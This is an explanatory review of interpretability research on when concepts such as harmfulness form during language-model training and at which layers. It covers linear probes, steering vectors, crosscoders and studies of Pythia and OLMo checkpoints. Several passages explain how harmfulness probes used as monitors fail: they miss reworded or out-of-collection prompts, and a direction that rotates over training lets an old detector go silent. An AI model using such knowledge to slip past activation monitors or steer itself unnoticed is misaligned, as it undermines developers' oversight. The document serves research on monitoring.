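# When and where safety-relevant concepts form in language models

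## What does it mean for a concept to form in a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found that activations often hold information that never appears in the output. From activations alone, they can often tell whether a request is harmful, whether a statement is true, what sort of person is writing, or whether the text looks like a test of the model. These concepts matter for safety because a developer can monitor them while a model runs, and because anyone who can edit the activations may be able to use them to change the model's behaviour.

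A model starts as random numbers and acquires concepts during training. Once trained, it processes text in a fixed series of steps. We can therefore ask when in training a concept such as harmfulness appears, and at which processing step. Both answers depend heavily on how we define "appears".

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Amber, a model that Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LLM360*, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 6.7 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model turns each token into a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers in sequence. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately. The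 layer then adds its result to the vector it received:

new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

This running total, one vector per token position, is called the residual stream. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, credit the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

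Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so what layer 5 writes can still be there at layer 25 unless a layer in between cancels it. That makes the stream a convenient place to look for concepts. Layer numbers do not compare well across models, though. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models in which the one with 410 million weights has 24 layers and the one with a billion has only 16. Layer 12 is halfway through the first and three quarters of the way through the second. Depth, a layer's position as a share of all layers, is therefore more useful than layer number.

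### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete modern training run. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Midtraining continues in the same way on 100 billion tokens selected to improve mathematics, code and question answering. A shorter stage then trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet reliably act as an assistant.

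Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. For the larger OLMo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

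The two halves are not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. A concept found in the OLMo 3 base model may therefore come partly from assistant-like text, and ruling that out requires looking at checkpoints from before midtraining. The order of stages also varies. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, ran RLVR before DPO, so "after DPO" refers to a different point in training for their models than for OLMo 3.

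A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. Liu and colleagues explain that developers save checkpoints routinely so that a run that crashes can restart from the last one. Researchers can also run the same prompts through a series of checkpoints to see when a concept appears.

### Which models have public checkpoints

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, set the pattern for saving models throughout training. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on each of two versions of a text collection. They gave all the models trained on the same version the same text in the same order. They saved each model before training, at step 1, at each doubling up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The closely spaced early saves help researchers study concepts that form fast. LLM360's first models were Amber and CrystalCoder,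 and it later added a much larger one in *K2-V2* (2025).

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released more of each OLMo generation than of the one before, from *OLMo* (2024) through *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) to OLMo 3. Most of the recent work on safety-relevant concepts relies on OLMo 3. Swiss public institutions publish the Apertus models, beginning with *Apertus* (2025).

| Family | Publisher | Sizes (weights) | Public checkpoints |
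|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model, pretraining only |
| LLM360 | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI and partners | Amber and CrystalCoder, 6.7 billion each; K2-V2, 70 billion | 360 for Amber, 143 for CrystalCoder, full training history for K2-V2 |
| OLMo | Ai2 | 1 to 32 billion | more than 500 for the first 7-billion model, thousands for OLMo 2, all intermediate ones for OLMo 3 |
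| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS | 8 and 70 billion | intermediate pretraining checkpoints; for version 1.5 also the post-training stages |

The list is still growing. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, accompanies a model with checkpoints from every major stage. Public checkpoints are usually easy to download, and the model card of Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* shows how to list the repository branches that hold them. Checking the downloaded files is still worthwhile. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared the files of a widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B and found checkpoints with different step labels but byte-for-byte identical weights. A researcher using those checkpoints would have found a concept stable between the labeled steps only because the weights were the same.

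Outside researchers mostly cannot do this kind of work on frontier models, the most capable ones. Xu and colleagues note that they can use these models only through proprietary interfaces, and an interface that returns text gives no access to the residual stream. Anyone can download the finished weights of an open-weight model and read its activations, but the intermediate checkpoints are usually missing. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of releases up to the end of 2023, Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral and Qwen all lack them. Training code and data details are missing too. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 model releases, and none of the 27 open-weight entries gave access to its training code or enough detail to reproduce its data.

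The companies that train frontier models could run the same studies on their own checkpoints. Everyone else has to study smaller models, often with around seven billion parameters, and guess how far the timings carry over to frontier models.

### Directions, scores and steering

Most of the studies rest on a few lines of arithmetic. To find a direction for harmfulness, a researcher runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

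v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

The vector v, called the difference in means, points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. The score of a new prompt with activation h is the dot product h·v, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A simple detector flags the prompt as harmful when its score passes a threshold, often the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. Any classifier that detects a concept from a weighted sum like this is a linear probe. The weights can also be chosen in other ways, most commonly by logistic regression, which fits them to separate the labelled examples as well as possible.

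The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means the harmful prompt scores higher in 9,000 of them. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can stay at 1 even when a fixed alarm threshold no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

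To compare directions from two checkpoints, researchers use cosine similarity, v·w divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Intuition from flat drawings misleads here. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, which looks like hardly any agreement, but two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for character traits from early OLMo 3 checkpoints. The earliest had a cosine of about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of pretraining, and they could still steer the finished model. (Real activations vary more along some directions than others, so chance overlap can be larger than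 the random figure.)

Steering means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes

h + c·v

where the number c sets the strength and, if negative, reverses the push. Activations change considerably in size over pretraining, so the same push may be violent at one checkpoint and negligible at another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues correct for this by expressing c as a fraction of the average activation length at the layer in question. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, instead applied one fixed strength to the top ten layers at once, after first fine-tuning every checkpoint briefly on dialogue. With recipes this different, a gap between two studies' dates for "the same" concept may come from the method as much as from the models.

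### Readable, steerable, used

A concept is *readable* at a given layer and checkpoint if a probe can decode it there. The measure is the probe's score on prompts not used to build it. A probe can still score well for uninteresting reasons, such as having memorised which words occur in which group. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check for this, a control task in which researchers give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those just as well. An untrained copy of the model is another useful baseline, because probes sometimes succeed on it too.

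A concept is *steerable* if adding its direction to the model's activations changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. Testing this requires generating text with and without the added vector, then rating it for both the concept and coherence, because a large enough vector in any direction will make the text odd. Random vectors of the same length provide a baseline.

A concept is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on it. To show this, researchers have to change the activations the model already produces. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model does at its task. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. For example, researchers can replace a harmless prompt's activations with a harmful prompt's to find which ones cause a refusal. Successfully steering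 a model by adding a vector to its activations does not prove that the model uses the concept, because the vector may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

The three do not always go together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers the history of the field, describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information present in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence alone. More recent experiments support this caution.

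Xun tested six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints each on simple answer-format tasks. At every size, probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint in the study. However, in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding random directions. In four of the other five, it pushed the answer the wrong way.

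Part of that gap may come from the choice of direction. Xun's probes used logistic regression, and *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, suggests that directions found this way are poor for steering. Marks and Tegmark built truth probes for LLaMA-2-13B and used them to make the model treat false statements as true. With one training set, the difference in means closed 77% of the gap between the model's answers on false and on true statements, while logistic regression closed only 13%, although the two kinds of probe classified about equally well. On the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two methods steered almost equally well. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) also supports this explanation. Restricting probes to directions with a strong effect on later computation made them steer much better, and median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So when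 steering along a probe fails, another direction for the same concept might have worked.

Even in a fully trained model, information that a probe can read from the activations may not be information the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active features. (A crosscoder does the same for several checkpoints or layers at once.) The features that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that drove the model's output. Removing features in the overlap flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1%.

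Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports tasks on which steering works even though applying the model's own output step to the middle layers does not reveal the relevant information. A trained probe is a less strict test and might have found something, so the result does not show that steering can work without any readable trace. Still, failing to read a concept with one method is weak evidence that it cannot be used for steering.

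### A worked example

Suppose that a model's activations had two numbers instead of thousands. At an early checkpoint, harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), with individual prompts scattered closely around those points. The direction is

v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

A typical harmful prompt scores 3×2 + 1×0 = 6 and a typical harmless one scores 2, so the threshold is the midpoint, 4. This means the detector flags a prompt when its first number is above 2. The detector works well, and the concept is readable.

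As training continues, the harmless average stays at (1, 1), but the harmful one moves to (1, 3). A researcher who recomputes the direction at this later checkpoint gets (0, 2), which separates the groups exactly as well as before, so by that measure the concept hasn't changed. But the new direction is at right angles to the old one, (2, 0), so the cosine between them is zero. If the old detector is still running, it gives a typical harmful prompt a score of 1×2 + 3×0 = 2, the same as a harmless one and well below the threshold. It therefore misses every typical harmful prompt, and the failure is hard to notice because the detector's output looks the same as it would if there were no harmful prompts.

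In a milder failure, both averages would move three units along the first axis, to (6, 1) and (4, 1). The direction and the ranking would stay the same, but the old threshold of 2 would flag everything. The developers could reset the threshold with a few labelled prompts. In the right-angle case, no threshold helps, so they need a new direction.

The averages alone are not enough to tell whether the concept is steerable or whether the model uses it. Adding the old direction to a harmless prompt at the later checkpoint gives (3, 1), which is where harmful prompts used to lie. Whether the model now refuses depends on whether its later layers still respond to the first number, and one can only find out by running it. To test whether the model uses the concept, one could set the second number to 2 for every prompt, which erases the new difference between the groups. If the model still refuses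 harmful requests and answers harmless ones, its refusals depend on something other than that difference.

The answers to two practical questions depend on these distinctions. When a concept becomes readable early in training, does that help developers monitor the model later? And does it make it easier for someone to steer the model without anyone noticing?

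## Which features appear first, in training and in depth?

It is hard to interpret when a model forms concepts of harmfulness or deception without knowing when concepts form in general. If most of what a model represents starts to take shape in the first one percent of training, an early harmfulness direction is unremarkable. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 provide this background by splitting activations into features, which often have a recognisable meaning, and tracking them through training. They studied grammar, repeated text, school subjects and general web text, mostly in Pythia models, and none covered a safety concept.

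### How a crosscoder dates a feature

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of features, each with a direction called its decoder vector. For each token, it computes how active every feature is, sets nearly all of those values to zero, and adds up the decoder vectors of the remaining features, each multiplied by its activity. Training brings the rebuilt activation close to the real one while keeping few features active. This works well for one checkpoint, but two autoencoders trained on different checkpoints produce unrelated lists, so feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other.

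A crosscoder produces one list for all checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through many checkpoints and recorded the activations at one layer, so that each token x came with one vector a_t(x) per checkpoint t. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_t, and the crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together to get a single list of feature activities:

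f(x) = σ( Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b )

Here b is a constant and σ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder matrix D_t, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared list:

â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + b_t

Training adjusts all of these matrices together to minimise

Σ_t ‖a_t(x) − â_t(x)‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω( f_i(x) · ‖d_i,t‖ )

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, d_i,t is feature i's decoder vector at checkpoint t, and ‖d_i,t‖ is its length. The function Ω roughly counts active features, and λ sets the weight of that count.

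The lengths of a feature's decoder vectors at different checkpoints indicate when the feature formed. Suppose that a feature is active on plural nouns, and that the checkpoint at step 100 does not yet distinguish plural nouns from other words. The feature's activity is the same for all checkpoints, so a long decoder vector at step 100 would increase both the error and the penalty. Training therefore shrinks that vector almost to zero. At a later checkpoint that does distinguish plural nouns, a long vector reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

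The lengths of a feature's decoder vectors are meaningful only relative to each other across checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which applies a crosscoder to a model's output weights, notes that one can multiply a feature's decoder vectors at every checkpoint by the same number, divide its activity by that number, and leave the penalty unchanged. Ge and colleagues therefore rescaled each feature's longest vector to 1 before plotting its growth. With only two checkpoints, the usual summary is the later length divided by the sum of both. For example, lengths of 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.75, so the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint.

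A date of this kind marks when a feature becomes readable, but doesn't show whether the model uses it. Ge and colleagues tested readability by training linear probes at every checkpoint to predict whether a given feature was active. The longer the feature's decoder vector, the smaller the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87.

### Most features start early, and complex ones tend to come late

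Ge and colleagues studied one middle layer in each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Some features existed before training, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 (0.7% of the way through training) and reached full length at widely varying times.

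The model's loss, its average prediction error, falls steeply well before step 1,000, so the model must be learning something else first. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with counts of how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it. Early in training, the predictions matched both, and the loss came close to the lowest value achievable from those counts alone. Ge and colleagues call this period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase. Around the transition, the number of dimensions the features occupied fell and then rose, which suggests the model compressed its initial features to make room for new ones.

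Within the feature phase, some kinds of features form before others. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a token has occurred before and help predict whatever followed it last time, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that are active only in particular contexts. Ge and colleagues also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random features. Features rated more complex tended to reach their peak length later, but the correlation was only 0.31. Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing, which is too little to predict when a particular concept will form.

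Most features stay once they have formed. The typical feature was present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. For comparison, a feature that forms at step 1,000 and never disappears would be present in 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. The features' directions are less stable. A feature's direction before step 1,000 is nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, and it keeps rotating slowly for the rest of training.

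Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found a similar pattern without a shared list. They trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints and four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They then matched features between neighbouring checkpoints if their activities over 20,000 token positions correlated at 0.5 or more. An unmatched feature counts as a birth if it is in the later checkpoint and as a death if it is in the earlier one.

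The rate of births per training step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps. Part of the drop may come from the unequal intervals, because the first covers 1,000 steps and the second 9,000, and a feature that appears and disappears within an interval isn't counted. But this can't explain the whole drop, because in Pythia-160M the total number of births, weighted by how many tokens each new feature responds to, fell eightfold even though the second interval was nine times longer. Stecher and colleagues also found that long-lived features already responded to much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, while their directions had barely begun to settle, so the direction that represents a concept can change while the concept stays much the same.

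That complicates the much later dates that Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They varied checkpoint, layer and model size, one at a time, using 26,074 exam questions. To track changes during training, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of the labelled features were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose, fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99%. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000.

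An autoencoder from the final checkpoint recognises features only in their final directions. It will miss a concept that the model already represents in another direction, so some features that seem to appear late may be old ones whose directions have changed. The authors suggest a reorganisation of the model's representations as one explanation for the dip at step 30,000. Their autoencoder also allows only one active feature per question, so a low share early in training may mean that the same few features were strongest every time.

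Models with up to 160 million weights activated fewer than 5% of the features, while the model with 410 million activated about 95%. Sawmya and colleagues interpret this as a minimum capacity for storing such concepts. But to compare the models, they had to rotate each small model's activations to fit those of the model with 12 billion, and Ge and colleagues found many interpretable features in Pythia-160M. The jump may therefore reflect how well the rotation works more than which concepts small models represent.

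### When features begin to affect behaviour

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tried to date the point at which a feature becomes causally important. Their task was subject–verb agreement. After "The granddaughters of every customer", for example, the model has to choose a plural verb despite the singular noun next to it. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each, and chose checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or activations. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated the effect of setting the feature's activity to zero:

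effect = m(without the feature) − m(with the feature)

where m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

A positive effect means that the feature was helping. Their measure, the relative indirect effect or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_t = |effect_t| / Σ_s |effect_s|

In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word ending "-ans" matters most at the first of three checkpoints, scoring 0.53 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.33 after 4 billion and 0.15 after 286 billion. At the same checkpoints, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people scores 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions scores 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. These examples are typical of a shift from features for particular tokens to features for grammatical categories. The shift continued after accuracy had levelled off, so it would not have shown up in a benchmark score. In the multilingual model BLOOM, many features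 that were specific to one language early in training later merged into features shared by several.

RelIE measures each checkpoint's share of a feature's effect, so a score of 0.99 could belong to a large effect or a small one, although Bayazit and colleagues set estimated effects below a fixed threshold to zero. RelIE is a better guide to timing than decoder length. When the researchers removed the ten most important features one at a time, the relative damage at two checkpoints correlated with RelIE at about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. The correlations with decoder length were 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. In one comparison of two early Pythia checkpoints, the correlation was 0.93 for RelIE and 0.32 for decoder length.

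In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (August 2026), Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues asked how little of an activation a model needs to make the same predictions. They split the feed-forward output into components at eight checkpoints and six layers in each of seven models, and fitted a mask that weights each component between 0 and 1. They then put the masked output back into the model and compared the new predictions with the original ones. A mask fitted to preserve the activation kept 73% of the total weight, while one fitted to preserve the predictions kept only 6.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

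This may mean that most of what one could read from these activations is irrelevant to the prediction. However, the masked activation was on average about as far from the original as the mean activation over all the text would be. The predictions may therefore also hardly depend on any single feed-forward output, because the rest of the residual stream bypasses it. Despite its title, the study gives no onset times. Bernas and colleagues say explicitly that they did not look for the first checkpoint at which a concept becomes sufficient and did not track individual concepts.

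Features that form early can matter a lot to a model's performance without being relevant to safety. Stecher and colleagues identified 51 features in Pythia-160M that persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. Removing all of them raised the loss by 0.90 nats, a large increase for a model whose loss is about 2.9. Nearly all of the increase came from removing the 19 features that were hardest to interpret, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text encoding. Removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and sentence openings, had almost no effect.

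### How far the dates depend on the method

| Study | Models | Basis for dating | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | decoder lengths at 32 checkpoints | web text, simple language tasks |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, about 1 billion weights | share of a feature's effect at two or three checkpoints | subject–verb agreement |
| Sawmya and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion | activity of the final model's features at 25 checkpoints | exam questions |
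| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 410M | matching activity patterns at seven checkpoints | general text |
| Bernas and colleagues | seven models, 70 million to about 1 billion | none for single features; masks at eight checkpoints | general text |

The start of the feature phase is the most robust of these results. Ge and colleagues found it near step 1,000 in two versions of Pythia-160M retrained with different random seeds, in a GPT-2 model from Stanford, and when they trained the crosscoder on a different text collection. Dates for individual features are less certain because, as *Learning to Read Out* notes of its own crosscoder, the same data can be split into sparse features in more than one way. Bayazit and colleagues got consistently good reconstructions with three seeds per crosscoder, and Stecher and colleagues' count of persistent features changed by at most 12% when they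 repeated their procedure with other seeds. Neither result guarantees that a second dictionary would contain the same plural-noun feature with the same date.

The size of the dictionary can also affect when a concept seems to appear. In their largest crosscoder, Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long repeated passages, each present during a different stretch of training. Smaller crosscoders split the concept into fewer features. Looking at only the last of the three would suggest that the model learned about repetition late, though it had represented repetition in some form since about step 2,000. The sparsity penalty can distort timing too. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, warns that a common form of the penalty can shrink a feature unevenly and make a shared feature look specific to one condition. Bayazit and colleagues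 used that form, while Ge and colleagues used a different one.

The definition of a persistent feature can affect how early such features seem to appear. Of the 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M, 73% were already present at step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues report that this figure rises under stricter definitions, to 86% for features present in at least five of the six checkpoints and to 100% for those present in all six. The last figure is true by definition, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints. Even the original definition excludes any feature that first appears after step 40,000.

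The spacing between checkpoints affects precision more than the overall picture. Ge and colleagues got nearly the same curves when they repeated their analysis with half as many checkpoints. A late first checkpoint is a more serious limitation. Bernas and colleagues started at step 1,000 or later in every model, after the statistical phase was largely over. Ge and colleagues also looked at BLOOM and OLMo 2 and found that neither had checkpoints early enough to show the transition. If a concept is already readable at the first available checkpoint, that checkpoint gives only an upper bound on when the concept became readable.

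### Early in training and early in depth

Before the first attention step, the residual stream at each position holds little besides the token itself, and some computations need several attention steps in sequence. To continue a repeated passage, for example, the model must first record, in one layer, which token came before each position. A later layer can then find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. Features that depend on the meaning of a whole sentence can therefore form only in later layers. Near the final layer, the model has to predict the next token, and its activations again correspond more closely to individual words.

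The evidence fits this account. In Pythia-12B, Sawmya and colleagues found that the activations of the first three layers resemble the input, those of layers 4 to 35 resemble one another, and those of the last layer differ from the rest. Features from the earliest layers faded in the middle of the network and partly returned at the end. In Pythia-160M, the persistent features that Stecher and colleagues found in layer 2 include many word endings and character fragments. By layer 8, the persistent features mostly concern how sentences open and how events relate in time.

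There is some reason to expect features to appear in the same order in training as in depth. Word-level features need little training, since even random weights give each token its own vector. A feature that builds on others is of little use until those others exist. The clearest link between the two orders comes from Ge and colleagues, who trained crosscoders on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M and found that most features in the first two layers already existed before training.

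Beyond those two layers, the link is weak. In most middle layers, features began to form around step 1,000, as they did in layer 6, but features within a single layer of Pythia-6.9B appeared anywhere from step 1,000 to step 100,000. Stecher and colleagues' counts for Pythia-160M also suggest a weak link. Layer 2 had 22 of its 29 persistent features by step 1,000, layer 5 had 11 of 16, and layer 8 had 4 of 6. The share fell from 76% in layer 2 to 67% in layer 8, but it would have risen if one more of the six features in layer 8 had been present by then.

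Bernas and colleagues measured the effects of masking across both training and depth, but not when concepts form. In the Pythia models, masking disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints but about equally at all depths. In EuroBERT-210M, which predicts hidden words within a text, the disturbance shrank over training and grew with depth. So the way an effect changes over training need not match the way it changes with depth.

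A layer can also lose features late in training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss continued to improve. Stecher and colleagues found no such drop in the last layer of Pythia-410M.

In a crosscoder trained on all layers at once, a feature's decoder lengths are a poor guide to where the feature sits. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that the lengths spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers, on average, drive each feature.

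For a concept such as harmfulness, the training step and the layer at which it first appears are both likely to depend on the prompts. If the harmful prompts contain words like "bomb" and the harmless ones do not, a probe could separate them in the first layer, perhaps even in an untrained model. Recognising that a question about killing a Python process is harmless requires combining information from several words. If other models develop as Pythia did, that ability should form along with other context-sensitive features, which in Pythia formed mostly after step 10,000.

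## When does a model begin to tell harmful requests from harmless ones?

A linear probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even in an untrained network. Maruyama and Pace found this when they tracked harmfulness through the training of OLMo 3 7B, in a technical report posted on LessWrong in 2026. Their probes scored an AUROC of about 0.9 before training began, when the model had learned nothing about harm. We therefore can't use a high score to determine when the concept formed unless we know what the probe is detecting.

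### Why an untrained model scores so high

Maruyama and Pace took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection sorted by type of harm, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used the seven most common BeaverTails categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they used 1,000 prompts to compute a direction and about 150 to test it. They computed the difference in means for each category, and for a balanced mixture of all seven, at 39 checkpoints: 28 from pretraining, five from midtraining, two from the long-document stage, and the base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct models. They used layer 15 throughout, about halfway through the model, because it gave the highest AUROC in the Instruct model.

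*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a study of moral concepts in OLMo models, reports that pretraining lasted 1,413,814 steps. That puts step 100,000 about 7% of the way through and Maruyama and Pace's last pretraining checkpoint, step 900,000, at 64%.

The untrained model can score well because it already has a separate random vector for each token. Attention in an untrained network has little reason to favour one token over another, so a prompt's activation is, very roughly, an average of its tokens' vectors:

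h(x) ≈ Σ_w f_w(x) e_w

Here e_w is the random vector for token w, and f_w(x) is the share of prompt x made up of that token. If w has an average share of p_w in harmful prompts and q_w in harmless ones, the difference in means is

v ≈ Σ_w (p_w − q_w) e_w

Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so in the dot product only matching tokens contribute much. With L as the length of a token vector, the score is

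h(x)·v ≈ L² Σ_w f_w(x) (p_w − q_w)

This is a word count. A prompt scores high if it contains many words that are more common in the harmful examples, and the network contributes only a separate label for each word.

Other work supports this explanation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) cites results from 2018 and 2019 in which probes on random networks did surprisingly well. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes for grammar did as well on an untrained network as on its token vectors alone. In a trained model, probes can also do well on averaged token vectors. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports 87% accuracy for a probe for the concept of ambition that uses such averages from Llama-3-8B, before the first layer has processed any context.

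### Taking the shortcuts away

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had shown the same problem in finished chat models from three families. Probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with more than 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. Probes on the first layer did almost as well as probes on the last.

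The probes did much worse on harmful prompts from other collections. One trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca, the pair Maruyama and Pace later used, had an accuracy of 99.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it caught only 29% of the prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. Some of that drop may come from a threshold for flagging prompts that doesn't suit the new collections. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca still flagged 79% of these cleaned AdvBench prompts, but only 4% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing. The threshold can't explain these results. The probe had evidently learned to recognise the form of the requests.

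These failures come more from the probes than from the models. When Wang and colleagues asked the same kinds of models whether prompts were harmful, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct on every collection of prompts they tried. The models can evidently tell that a request is harmful, but a probe trained on badly matched examples can miss it.

Maruyama and Pace tried to remove the shortcuts in two ways. First, they had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning, and scored the rewritten prompts along the original directions. Some early scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, however, the untrained model still scored close to the maximum, so the rewriting must have left some cue in place. That cue may have been length or punctuation, because the rewriting instructions specified the same average length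 and punctuation as the training examples only for harmful prompts.

Maruyama and Pace then used Wang and colleagues' test sets, and the untrained model scored close to chance only on the cleaned versions. In an earlier version of their report, they put that score at about 0.5 to 0.7. From there, the scores rose fairly steadily over training, as one would expect of a learned concept.

| Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Remaining differences | AUROC early in training |
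|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Alpaca | words, phrasing, source | about 0.9 or higher, even untrained |
| BeaverTails, reworded | Alpaca, reworded | phrasing, source | 0.6–0.8 in some categories, near ceiling for violence and privacy |
| MaliciousInstruct | several unrelated collections | words, phrasing, source | unexpectedly high at some checkpoints |
| AdvBench, HarmBench | the same prompts, cleaned | mainly the harmful content | about 0.5–0.7 untrained |
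| AdvBench, HarmBench | the same prompts, cleaned and paraphrased | harmful content and phrasing | high again at some checkpoints |

The harmless prompts in the paraphrased sets have the same content as those in the cleaned sets, but they no longer share the phrasing of the harmful prompts. That difference was enough to bring back the high early scores.

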